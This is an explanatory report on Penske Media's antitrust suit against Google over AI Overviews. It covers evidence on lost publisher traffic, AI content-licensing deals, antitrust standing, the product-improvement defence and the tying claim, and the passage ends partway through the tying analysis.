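*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomized experiment, found that AI Overviews reduce clicks to other websites by about 40% on searches where they appear. A publisher's total search traffic falls by less, because many searches don't produce an AI Overview. It is much harder to say how much of Penske's own decline AI Overviews caused.

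### What Penske said it had lost

Penske Media reported "significant declines" in clicks from Google since AI Overviews arrived, but did not say how large they were. Its main figure was for affiliate revenue, the commissions from shopping links, which had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. Penske blamed the drop on fewer referrals from Google.

Penske also tracked the share of results pages linking to its sites that showed an AI Overview. That share rose sharply to about 20% between late 2024 and early 2025. The timing is awkward for Penske, because its affiliate revenue had already fallen by a third while AI Overviews were still spreading across those pages. That revenue may even have peaked before Google launched the feature in May 2024.

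Penske also complained that its search impressions, the number of times its links appear in results, had fallen. An AI Overview pushes links down the page but doesn't remove them, so a drop in impressions suggests another cause, such as lower rankings or fewer searches on Penske's subjects.

### The outside figures in Penske's filings

Penske relied on three figures from other companies.

The first, a 34.5% fall in clicks on the top ordinary result, comes from Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing. Ahrefs published it in April 2025 after analysing 300,000 search terms, according to PPC Land, and raised its estimate to 58% in February 2026. Ahrefs compared observed click rates and didn't run an experiment, so other changes in Google's results or people's habits could account for part of either figure.

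Bain & Company, a consultancy, reported in February 2025 that about 60% of searches end without the user visiting another website. This figure covers all searches, with or without an AI Overview. Many searches ended that way long before 2024, since someone checking the weather, for example, seldom needs to leave the results page. SparkToro, a market research company, put the share as high as 68% in the US in early 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but that figure also covers all searches.

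Penske Media's February 2026 brief cited Similarweb's estimate that 83% of searches with an AI Overview end without a click. That estimate doesn't measure how many of those searches would have ended without a click anyway. Semrush, another marketing software company, put the rate for search terms with AI Overviews at 38% in October 2025, down from more than 45% in January 2025, AdExchanger reported. The two companies' figures probably differ more because of which searches each company counts, and what it counts as a click, than because of how people behave.

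### The Pew browsing study

The Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the dispute, published better evidence in July 2025. A representative panel of 900 US adults let Pew record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches that month, and about 18% of them produced an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

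| What users did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

This doesn't prove that AI Overviews halve clicks. Google is more likely to show one for a long query or a question, and people asking a question may need only a short answer. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of queries and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but they make no causal claim, because the adjustments can't capture everything a person wanted from a search.

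The researchers also had to reload the results pages on 10 and 11 April to see which ones had AI Overviews. Some pages will have gained or lost one since March and so been put in the wrong group. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap may have been somewhat wider.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University avoided the problem of different queries by randomly choosing who would see AI Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. In the first two groups, more than 95% of people either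 noticed no change or weren't sure.

After two weeks, people who saw AI Overviews made 37 clicks to outside websites per 100 searches that triggered one, while people whose extension hid them made 62, according to PPC Land's report of the revised results. Agarwal and Sen calculate a 39.8% reduction. With the AI Overview, 73% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without it. So even if Similarweb's 83% is correct, it would include many searches that would not have sent anyone to a publisher anyway.

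On searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate. If people in one group had been more inclined to click in general, they should have clicked more on these searches too.

Almost all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google usually puts them. Hiding one that appeared lower down made no measurable difference. But Google may place them lower for different kinds of searches, so this doesn't prove that moving them down would restore the clicks.

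The researchers found no change in clicks on advertisements in the search results, although they measured this less precisely. People who saw AI Overviews didn't search more often either, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks.

I would trust the 40% figure more than any other here, but the experiment left out phones, and its participants were paid volunteers who browsed fairly often. It also doesn't show what a publisher would gain by opting out alone, since the AI Overview would usually stay on the page.

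The AI Mode group made even fewer outside clicks, 36 per 100 searches of all kinds, compared with 53 for people using ordinary Google. Many people in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this is only weak evidence of what might happen if AI Mode replaced the usual results page.

### Why the loss in total visits is smaller

AI Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches in the experiment. If they remove 40% of clicks on those searches and none on the rest, total clicks to outside websites fall by about 16%. Using Pew's figure of 18% of searches instead, the fall would be about 7%. Both calculations assume that searches with and without AI Overviews would otherwise produce similar numbers of clicks per search.

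Reports from publishers are roughly in line with this. Penske Media cited estimates that many publishers' sites had lost 10% to 25% of their click-through traffic in a year. In mid-2025, Digital Content Next, the trade body that Kint runs, surveyed the kind of publisher it represents. It found a median fall of 10% in Google referrals over eight weeks compared with a year earlier, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). These figures include losses from all causes, not just AI Overviews.

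Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews on Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until 2025. The researchers therefore compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and in French. After May 2024, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

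Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If all the loss came from them, American search visits would have fallen by about 13%, which is much closer to the experiment's result. The American decline would be smaller if some of the loss came from readers elsewhere, and Google did extend AI Overviews to other countries later in 2024.

The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence than the experiment because anything else that changed in English-speaking countries but not in Germany or France could produce the same pattern. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much unrelated drift it would take to undermine their result, and the margin was not wide. The result held for drift of up to 40% of the largest shift they had seen before May 2024 with German as the comparison, and up to 35% with French.

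Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to Zhang and colleagues, who found that comments on Reddit rose after AI Overviews arrived. Google's AI answers often cite Reddit, which isn't usually among the top ordinary results, so Reddit had fewer clicks to lose and more attention to gain than a magazine that already ranked first.

### Other reasons for falling traffic

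Search traffic was falling at some publishers well before AI Overviews. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but AI Overviews were available to all US users for only the last year of that period.

In August 2024, three months after AI Overviews launched, Google changed how it ranks pages. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that this could also have affected publishers' search traffic. In its data, direct visits to news publishers, which don't come through a search engine, also fell after May 2024. AI Overviews can't divert readers who don't search, so some of the decline must have another explanation.

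Chatbots may also account for some of the traffic publishers have lost. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Households that started using ChatGPT searched more at first. After 20 to 30 weeks, their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average, relative to households that hadn't yet started. ChatGPT doesn't replace the lost visits, since only 5.4% of its sessions led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

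Households chose when to start using ChatGPT, so their search habits might have changed even without it. In the period that Shi and colleagues studied, no more than about 8% of households used ChatGPT on desktop computers in any month. ChatGPT probably explains only a small part of publishers' losses up to mid-2025, though more people use chatbots now.

Data from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, allow a rough estimate of the effect of AI Overviews alone. The agency studied 3,119 informational search terms across 42 organizations. Between June 2024 and September 2025, the click rate on ordinary results fell by 61% for terms with AI Overviews and by 41% for terms without them, PPC Land reported. If the rate for the first group had fallen by only 41%, it would have kept 59% of its original level instead of 39%. AI Overviews would then account for a cut of about a third, which is close to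 the experiment's 40% and much smaller than the headline figure of 61%.

### Google's account

Google disputes that its AI answers are reducing traffic to websites. In August 2025 Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, wrote that click volume was "relatively stable" and that click quality was rising. Penske Media objected that she gave no figures. Google also called Pew's methods flawed.

Reid's statement about volume could be true without helping publishers much. Total clicks can hold steady if people search more, or if forums and video sites gain what magazines lose. Penske's claim was about the traffic publishers receive, which can't be determined from Google's total.

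Her argument about quality is easier to test. She told PPC Land that AI Overviews replace shallow visits, in which somebody would have glanced at a headline and left, while people who want to spend ten minutes with an article still click. If so, the remaining clicks should be better on average. Agarwal and Sen compared time spent on the page and how quickly people left, and found no difference between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't, so the visits that publishers lost seem to have been about as good as the ones they kept.

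Marc Najork, a scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a July 2023 presentation that Penske Media quoted that "direct answers reduce search referral traffic". He expected publishers to lose visits mostly from searches for information, and those searches drove the result in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

Google's reports to site owners count how often their links appear in its AI answers, as Search Engine Journal noted, and now also count the clicks on those links. They don't show how many clicks a site would have received without the AI answers. Google could measure this by hiding AI Overviews from a random sample of users, as Agarwal and Sen did with a few hundred people, but it hasn't published the results of any such test.

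### From searches to advertising income

Kory Grow's top-ranked article about Ozzy Osbourne shows what these percentages could mean in money. The inputs are:

- **Searches:** 100,000, an invented number.
- **Clicks on the top ordinary result:** 23 per 100 searches without an AI Overview and 12 with one at the top of the page. Agarwal and Sen measured these averages across many websites in the April version of their paper.
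- **Page views:** one per click, an assumption.
- **Advertising income:** $8.99 to $30.81 per 1,000 page views. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan derived this range from industry benchmarks, and Penske's actual rates may differ.

The example also assumes that nobody clicks through to the article from a citation in the AI Overview, and that the top result gets 23 clicks per 100 searches when there is no AI Overview.

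| Searches that show an AI Overview | Clicks to the article | Advertising income | Fall in clicks and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,000 | $207–$709 | – |
| 20% (Penske's figure for early 2025) | 20,800 | $187–$641 | 10% |
| 41% (the experiment's figure) | 18,490 | $166–$570 | 20% |
| All | 12,000 | $108–$370 | 48% |

If every search shows an AI Overview, Rolling Stone loses 11,000 visits and between $99 and $339. The sum is small for one article, but Google's index holds 6.7 million Penske pages. Rolling Stone also loses the chance to turn some of those visitors into subscribers.

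The 20% row is the most useful for judging Penske's losses. At that level, AI Overviews would take about a tenth of the clicks. Even if nobody clicked through from those searches, Penske would lose only about a fifth of its clicks, while its affiliate revenue fell by more than a third. Unless shopping searches showed AI Overviews more often than Penske's average, or those visits were worth more, most of the fall in affiliate revenue by the end of 2024 probably had other causes. Penske would have had to separate those out to prove its damages at trial.

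## What do other AI companies pay for publishers' content, and why did that matter to the case?

AI companies pay roughly $20 million to $60 million a year for the largest text licences with reported prices. Google pays most publishers nothing for the pages it uses in AI Overviews. Penske argued that this difference protects Google's hold on search, because rivals have to pay for something that Google gets free. The judge dismissed that claim because he found that publishers lacked standing to bring it.

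### What AI companies are buying

According to Kint, the judge said at the August hearing that a market was clearly forming for the content AI products need. Penske Media had described three such markets in its February brief, one for each way of using an article.

Republishing means copying text and showing it to users, as a chatbot does when it displays a passage from Kory Grow's interviews with Ozzy Osbourne. The other two uses are training and grounding. Penske treats all three as separate products because permission for one doesn't include the others. A magazine might let a chatbot quote its articles, with links, but refuse to let anyone train a model on them.

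Google objected that the three markets aren't distinct, because a publisher can license the same article for several uses at once. The deals give this objection some support, since buyers often license two or three uses in one contract. But Penske had a reasonable fallback argument that Google was using its power in search to avoid competing for content, whether there was one market or three.

Penske also cited a 2025 copyright case in which a federal court in California discussed a "market for licensing for AI-training purposes." That case concerned what evidence the parties had to exchange, so it's weak support for a market in the antitrust sense, and the contracts are better evidence.

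### Who pays, and how much

Penske cites few prices in its brief. It puts OpenAI's content agreements at "tens of millions" of dollars, and mentions OpenAI's partnership with the Washington Post and a licensing programme at Perplexity, an AI search company. It also acknowledges that this market is "opaque" to outsiders because the companies seldom disclose their terms.

Press reports and company announcements provide some of the remaining information. The Wall Street Journal reported the prices of the New York Times and News Corp deals below, and Reuters reported the price of Reddit's deal.

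| Buyer | Seller | Year | Main use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The New York Times | 2025 | Summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa; training | $20–25 million a year |
| OpenAI | The Washington Post | 2025 | Summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT | Undisclosed |
| Perplexity | Publishers in its Comet Plus programme | 2025 | Answers and other uses in its AI products | Shares of an initial $42.5 million pool |
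| Google | Associated Press | 2025 | Live news for the Gemini chatbot | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | News Corp | 2024 | Answers in ChatGPT; improving its models | Over $250 million across five years, partly in credits |
| Google | Reddit | 2024 | Training and other uses of its posts | About $60 million a year |

In February 2026 Microsoft added a marketplace where publishers set terms and AI companies pay according to how much they use. Penske quoted Microsoft's announcement, which said that the old exchange of content for distribution "does not translate cleanly to an AI-first world".

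These deals show that large companies will pay for the kinds of use that Penske says Google gets for free. The prices don't show what Google would owe Penske, because the New York Times sells a very large archive and a daily supply of news, and News Corp's total includes credits for OpenAI's products.

Google appears twice in the table, so it does pay for some content. In both deals it bought a direct supply of data, which may be faster or easier to use than copies collected by a crawler. Neither deal shows that Google would pay a magazine for ordinary web pages it already crawls.

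Google may be starting to pay publishers. According to Press Gazette, it is testing a programme that pays them when their content makes a "significant" contribution to its AI features. Rolling Stone would presumably qualify if an AI Overview took most of its text from Grow's article, but if the overview took one sentence from each of ten magazines, perhaps none of them would. A publisher that can't refuse the use has little power to dispute Google's decision about what counts as significant, or the rate it pays.

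### Why Google could pay nothing

Penske and Chegg said that in a competitive market Google would pay to republish their work or train on it, The Business Times reported. They said Google doesn't pay because, unlike other AI companies, it can punish publishers that refuse to let it use their work.

If OpenAI wants Rolling Stone's articles and won't pay, Rolling Stone can block its crawler and keep nearly all its search visitors. Google uses one crawler for search and AI, which at the time made it "unblockable", in the words of the head of People Inc., another magazine publisher. Smaller search engines sent too few visitors to replace Google's. Emmerich Newspapers, one of the local publishers whose suit failed in March, told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that its next-largest source of search traffic after Google was DuckDuckGo, at 0.17%.

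Penske says no search engine could make such a demand in a market with several strong competitors, because a publisher could leave the engine that insisted on free content for AI and get its readers from the others.

This argument is persuasive for AI uses but less so for search itself. Microsoft's Bing has a small share of searches and doesn't pay publishers to index their pages either, so free indexing doesn't prove market power. Publishers accept it because they want the visitors. Penske's better evidence is that it couldn't refuse Google the extra uses, which other companies were paying for.

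### From free content to a stronger monopoly

The law doesn't forbid a monopolist from getting a bargain. For its monopoly maintenance claim, Penske had to connect the bargain to competition among search engines. The argument goes like this:

1. Google's search monopoly lets it obtain content for AI at a price of zero.
2. Rivals that want the same content have to pay for it.
3. An AI answer therefore costs a rival more to produce than it costs Google.
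4. The higher cost makes it harder for rivals to enter search or grow, so Google keeps its monopoly, which in turn keeps content free.

Economists have a related theory called raising rivals' costs, in which a dominant company normally raises the price of something its competitors need, for example by buying up the supply. Penske's version is weaker because rivals pay the same amount whether or not Google pays. Penske therefore wrote that Google raises its competitors' "relative costs".

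The following example uses invented numbers. Google and a rival each earn $14 in advertising for every 1,000 AI answers and spend $10 on computing. The rival gives 10 billion answers a year and pays publishers $30 million, or $3 per 1,000 answers. Google gives 100 billion answers a year. The last two columns show what Google would keep if it had to pay publishers the same flat $30 million, and if it had to pay the same $3 per 1,000 answers.

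| Per 1,000 answers | Rival | Google, content free | Google, flat $30 million fee | Google, same rate as rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising income | $14.00 | $14.00 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| Computing | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Content | $3.00 | $0.00 | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| Left over | $1.00 | $4.00 | $3.70 | $1.00 |

With free content, Google keeps four times as much per answer as its rival. It could use the extra money to improve its answers or to pay phone makers to feature its search engine.

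But the result depends heavily on how publishers charge. If everyone pays the same flat fee, Google spreads it over ten times as many answers and still keeps $3.70, so nearly all of its advantage comes from its size. If publishers charge by use, as in Microsoft's marketplace, the whole advantage comes from getting content free. Publishers would probably also ask a bigger user for a bigger flat fee, which would put Google somewhere between the last two columns.

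Penske also argued for the same conclusion on the grounds that if publishers earn less, they will publish less good work, and search results will get worse. Google called this "sky-is-falling hyperbole". Penske replied that it was ordinary supply and demand, and the basic logic is sound, since people produce less of something when it pays less. It's harder to see how this would protect Google, because Bing and ChatGPT draw on the same web and their answers would get worse too. Google's monopoly would become safer only if the decline hurt its rivals more than it hurt Google.

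### Google's replies

Google argued that licensing an article doesn't use it up. According to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026), Google's argument was that Penske can sell the same piece to several buyers and that Google's use of it doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

Google's crawling of Rolling Stone doesn't stop OpenAI from getting the same articles, which makes this different from the usual cases of hoarding. A dominant steelmaker could deprive its rivals of ore by buying all of it, because a mine can sell each tonne only once.

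It's a weaker reply to Penske's complaint about its own income. Penske said that Google took the content on worse terms than a competitive buyer would have to offer, which was enough for an antitrust violation. It didn't claim that Google had stopped it from selling to others. Google's free use might also lower what others will pay. If anyone can get the main points of Grow's interviews from an AI Overview, a chatbot company may see less value in a licence to summarize them. That effect would be hard to measure because so many terms are confidential.

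Google also used Penske's evidence about licensing against it. Penske's complaint described publishers signing paid deals with several AI companies, and Google argued that rivals were unlikely to be shut out of such an active market. Google had made the same point in its first motion, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search*.

The deals can support both sides. To show that it lost money, Penske needed evidence that its content had a price, and the deals provide it. To show that Google's monopoly had become more secure, Penske needed evidence that paying for content held rivals back, and on this point the deals favour Google. Amazon and Microsoft each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so paying $25 million for the New York Times is unlikely to determine whether either can compete. The cost matters more to a start-up,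 but Perplexity set up its $42.5 million pool voluntarily to attract publishers.

Google next replied that it had not stopped any search rival from getting the content for free. Penske had alleged that "some" competitors must pay much more, and Google took this to mean that others pay nothing. Penske called that reading of its complaint unreasonable.

Google had a point about the industry, though. AI companies have trained on a lot of text without buying licences, which is why authors sued Anthropic and Meta. If courts allow unlicensed training, Google's rivals can train without paying for licences either. Penske's argument would then rest mostly on grounding, because a chatbot needs fresh pages for that and publishers can block its crawler.

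Finally, Google said that antitrust law encourages companies to lower their costs. It cited a 2018 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected Philadelphia taxi companies' claim against Uber. Penske Media answered that the court approved of lower costs when they lead to more competition, better products and lower prices, and that Google's savings had the opposite effect. Even at this stage, Penske had to make that effect on competition plausible.

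### How much could free content explain?

Google was a monopolist before AI Overviews existed, so free content for AI can't explain how it became one. It might partly explain why Google remains one, but other advantages look larger.

Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, attributes Google's lasting power to its default positions on phones and browsers, its web index and its data about users. Sharma's account also makes the extra $3 per 1,000 answers in the worked example look less important. Judge Mehta accepted in his 2025 remedies decision that no other company could outbid Google for the default contracts. If that was already true, the extra money would increase Google's lead in the bidding but wouldn't change who wins the contracts.

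The court's remedies address some of these advantages. Google has to share index and user data with qualified competitors and license its search results to them. A competitor may use the licensed results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year, and that share is meant to decline over the five-year licence. Sharma notes that these rivals will still have to invest heavily in their own systems.

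Content costs could matter more as competition in search shifts to AI answers. Sharma doubts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will seriously reduce Google's power without further intervention. Penske would have had difficulty showing how much of their weakness against Google came from paying publishers.

### Were publishers the right plaintiffs?

The judge didn't need to settle any of this, because he found that Penske and Chegg lacked antitrust standing to sue over harm to competition in general search. An antitrust plaintiff must show more than that a company broke the law and that the plaintiff lost money as a result.

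The Supreme Court explained why in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, had taken over failing bowling alleys and kept them open. A competing operator said the takeovers were illegal and sued for the profits it would have made if the alleys had closed. The Court rejected the claim because the operator's loss came from increased competition, which antitrust law exists to protect.

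In the local newspapers' case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia said that to meet the test, a plaintiff must take part in the relevant market and suffer its injury "in the market where competition is being restrained". Customers and competitors usually qualify, and suppliers sometimes do, for instance when buyers form a cartel to push down the price they pay.

Penske is neither someone who searches on Google nor a rival search engine, so it needed another way in. It offered two.

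Penske said it was both a supplier of content for Google's index and a buyer of search traffic, which it received in exchange for its pages. It called these exchanges "two sides of the same market", and so counted both its missing licence fees and its lost readers as injuries in general search. Google replied that any underpayment happened in a separate market for the material a search engine needs.

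Penske argued that its injury was bound up with that of Google's rivals, relying on *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982). In that case, a health insurer had allegedly conspired with psychiatrists to keep psychologists out of the market by refusing to reimburse the psychologists' patients. The psychologists were the targets, but the Supreme Court let a patient sue because her loss was "inextricably intertwined" with theirs. Penske said it was in the patient's position because Google, by refusing to pay publishers, gained an advantage over AI companies that did pay.

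The judge wrote that "Neither theory persuades", according to Search Engine Journal, and added that other plaintiffs before him had failed in the same way. In March he had rejected a very similar argument from the local newspapers, who also called themselves suppliers of content and buyers of traffic. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026) reported that the newspapers hadn't shown they took part in the market they said Google had restrained. PYMNTS reported that the judge tied their harm to online news instead.

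Under the test the judge used in March, the order of events is a problem for Penske's supplier argument. Rolling Stone loses its fee as soon as Google uses its article without paying. Any harm to competition in search comes later, if rivals struggle to pay for their own licences. If OpenAI paid for its licences easily and took half of Google's users, Rolling Stone would still have lost the same fee, so its injury doesn't depend on the harm that makes monopoly maintenance illegal.

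Penske could reply that Google was able to withhold the fee only because it had already broken the law to keep its monopoly. *Brunswick* does not rule out claims for injuries from anticompetitive acts that an earlier violation made possible. But Penske would then have to show that taking the content was itself anticompetitive, either because it weakened Google's rivals or because of Google's power as a buyer.

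The comparison with *McCready* is better, but it covers only the licensing fees Google didn't pay Penske. Keeping that money supposedly gives Google an edge over OpenAI. The comparison doesn't cover Penske's lost visitors, because losing them doesn't raise anyone's licensing costs. Even for the fees, the link is looser than in *McCready*, where refusing to reimburse a patient pushed her directly towards a psychiatrist. Google's refusal to pay Penske doesn't push anybody away from ChatGPT.

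Penske Media also argued that nobody was better placed to sue, since Google's competitors couldn't claim damages for fees that publishers never received. That's true of the fees, but an AI company that competes with Google is a more natural plaintiff for harm to competition in search. It could establish standing much more easily, though it would have to prove that paying publishers had made it a weaker competitor to Google, which Penske only had to allege.

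## Can an improvement to a product break antitrust law?

An improvement to a product can break antitrust law if a monopolist uses the new design to shut out competition, though US courts are reluctant to find that one has. Judge Mehta doesn't appear to have dismissed any of Penske's claims because AI Overviews are an improvement, since Search Engine Journal's claim-by-claim account of the ruling gives other grounds for each. Penske's tying claim failed because the judge accepted a related argument from Google, that AI Overviews are part of its search engine.

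### Why courts protect improvements

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company from keeping a monopoly by means other than competing well. Making a better product is the standard example of competing well, which is why Google's lawyers kept calling AI Overviews a "product improvement" at the hearing.

According to The Fashion Law, Google compared AI Overviews in its January motion to two older features, featured snippets (short extracts from a web page that Google displays above the links) and knowledge panels (boxes of facts about a person or place). Google argued that courts had already accepted such features as lawful improvements.

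These features can hurt websites too. If Google answers "How old was Ozzy Osbourne?" at the top of the page, the person asking doesn't need to click on a link, and some website loses a visit. But if everyone who lost business to a better product could sue, companies would have good reason not to improve their products.

The judge replied that improvements aren't fully immune from antitrust law. Two appeals court decisions show how much protection they do get.

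### United States v. Microsoft

The D.C. Circuit's decisions bind Judge Mehta, so *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) matters most. In the 1990s nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, threatened that dominance because developers could write programs to run on the browser instead of on Windows. If enough of them did, people could buy a computer with any operating system. Microsoft responded by building its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows 98 in ways that discouraged computer makers from installing Navigator.

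The court wrote that judges are "properly very skeptical" of claims that a dominant company's new design has harmed competition. Companies in competitive markets redesign their products all the time, and sometimes the new version no longer works with a rival's. But the court added that this doesn't make every design by a monopolist lawful. It set out a sequence for deciding:

1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed competition, and not only a competitor.
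2. The monopolist may then offer a justification, for example that the change made its product more efficient or more attractive. The justification has to be genuine.
3. The plaintiff may rebut it.
4. If the plaintiff can't, it must show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

At every step, the court looks at the effect of the conduct. It considers evidence of the monopolist's intent only to help determine the likely effect.

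The court then applied this to three design decisions.

| What Microsoft did | How it hurt Navigator | Microsoft's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove | Computer makers didn't want to test and support two browsers | None | Illegal |
| Put browser code in the same files as Windows code | Deleting the browser would have crippled Windows | No specific benefit | Illegal |
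| Sometimes opened Internet Explorer even if the user had chosen another browser | People had less reason to use Navigator | Some Windows features needed technology that Navigator lacked | Lawful, because the government offered no rebuttal |

Microsoft lost on the first two designs because it didn't adequately justify them, and won on the third because nobody rebutted its justification. The court therefore never had to weigh a design's real benefits against its harms.

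Penske would have had trouble at the first step. Navigator could have weakened the Windows monopoly, but Rolling Stone isn't a rival search engine, and taking its readers doesn't make Google's search monopoly safer. Penske had to rely on the less direct argument that free content gives Google an advantage over AI companies that pay for it.

At the second step, Google has a much better answer than Microsoft had, because an AI Overview gives the user something visible. Penske's best rebuttal would have been that Google could have offered the same answers while letting publishers opt out. Google built an opt-out switch in 2026, which suggests that its earlier refusal to offer one wasn't essential to the product. But the answers might be worse if many publishers opted out, so Google could still argue that the old policy had a benefit.

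### Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, is friendlier to defendants. Silverman (2010) wrote the court's opinion in *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco Health Care*, a case about the clip and pad sensors that plug into a monitor to measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. Tyco dominated the sensor market, but its patent was due to expire in November 2003, which would let other companies sell cheap copies. Tyco charged just over $10 a sensor, and one competitor planned to charge as little as $5.75.

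Before the patent ran out, Tyco launched a new system, OxiMax. It moved the calibration data, which a monitor needs to interpret the sensor's signal, from the monitor to a chip in the sensor. Hospitals could then adopt new types of Tyco sensor without replacing or reprogramming their monitors. But the new monitors didn't work with the generic sensors, which had no such chip. Hospitals and other health care providers sued, saying they had overpaid.

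The court ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that a design change that gives consumers a new benefit is lawful, even if it harms competitors, unless the monopolist also abuses its power in some other way when introducing it. The court saw "no room" for weighing an improvement's value against its harm. It reasoned that judges have no way to calculate the right amount of innovation, and that a small advance now may lead to a large one later. It also noted that the D.C. Circuit had included such weighing in its *Microsoft* test but had never applied it.

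The benefit doesn't have to be large. The hospitals had evidence that doctors didn't find some of the new features very useful, and the court still counted OxiMax as an improvement. Under that standard, Penske would gain little by proving that AI Overviews are sometimes wrong.

The exception for other abuses is more promising. Silverman accepted that withdrawing an old product can be illegal if it effectively forces customers to take the new one. Tyco stopped making its old monitors, but hospitals could buy from a rival, Masimo, and many did. Tyco's share of new monitor sales fell to 35% in 2006. A publisher that disliked Google's terms had no comparable alternative.

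The judge's remark about immunity closely follows this opinion's statement that design changes "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". Penske Media had quoted that statement in its February brief, so the judge was probably restating a familiar rule that Google's lawyers would have struggled to dispute. In the next paragraph, the court explains why a genuine improvement usually doesn't break antitrust law.

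### Penske's reply: the complaint is about the content

Penske Media answered that the improvement defence "ignores the core" of its allegations. It objected to Google using its search monopoly to make publishers supply the content, and didn't claim that search engines should never be allowed to write answers.

A supermarket that dominates a region might develop a better ready meal, then tell farmers it will stop stocking their vegetables unless they supply the ingredients for free. That demand could still be illegal even if customers love the meal.

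Courts do draw this distinction. Penske cited a 2025 ruling on Google's advertising business, in which Judge Leonie Brinkema found a Google policy anticompetitive because it used monopoly power to deprive publishers of choice. The reply also fits the exception in *Allied Orthopedic* for "leverage of monopoly power". Judge Mehta seems to have taken the reply seriously at the hearing, where he described the improvement as built on publishers' backs.

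But the reply covers only part of what Penske said it had lost. The lost licence fee comes from how Google gets the content, but Penske also lost readers because of what Google shows on the page, by its account. If Google had paid Rolling Stone for Kory Grow's article on Osbourne, the AI Overview would still have satisfied some people who might otherwise have clicked. Penske could say that with a real choice it would have refused a licence or charged enough to cover the lost readers, though refusing alone wouldn't have brought all of them back.

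Penske also argued that whether something is an improvement is a question of fact, which the court should not decide as early as a motion to dismiss. It pointed to a New York case in which the judge refused at that stage to accept Google's description of a change in its advertising technology as a mere redesign. *Microsoft* and *Allied Orthopedic* support Penske to some extent, because the courts in both cases ruled after the parties had gathered evidence.

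A judge can still end such a case early. As Silverman recounts, a photo-processing company sued Kodak over a new film that required new paper and chemicals, but never claimed that the film was no better than the old one. In *Foremost v. Kodak* (1983), the Ninth Circuit held that the company had no case under section 2 because it had alleged only that a new product was incompatible with older ones. Penske alleged more than that, but it had to show that Google's way of getting content was itself an antitrust violation. Those claims failed for other reasons, chiefly the lack of an agreement and of standing.

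### The tying claim and the test of separate demand

Penske's tying claim does attack the design. It said that Google forces people who want a search engine to take AI Overviews as well. To succeed, Penske needed to show four things:

- Search and AI Overviews are separate products.
- Google has market power in search, which it didn't contest at this stage.
- Users have no choice but to take both.
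- The arrangement closes off a substantial amount of business to others.

The test for separate products comes from *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans had an exclusive contract with one firm of anesthesiologists, so anyone who had surgery there had to use that firm. Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist the hospital turned away, sued. The hospital said it sold a single package, since nobody can have an operation without an anesthetic.

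The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that whether there are one or two products depends on "the character of the demand" and not on how closely the two things work together. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist, and anesthesiologists usually billed separately, so there were two products. Hyde lost anyway because the hospital had too little market power. In a later case, against Kodak, the Court asked whether enough customers want the items separately to make it efficient to sell them that way.

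Penske Media offered several reasons to think that search and AI Overviews pass this test:

- **Purpose:** a search engine sends people to other websites, and Google designed AI Overviews to keep them on its own page.
- **Google's own history:** for years Google offered "10 blue links" without AI answers, and AI Mode now offers the AI answers separately.
- **Other companies:** OpenAI and most of Google's other AI competitors don't run a general search engine, while DuckDuckGo lets its users turn AI features off.
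- **The judge's own words:** in December 2025 he wrote that search and generative AI "are not completely interchangeable".

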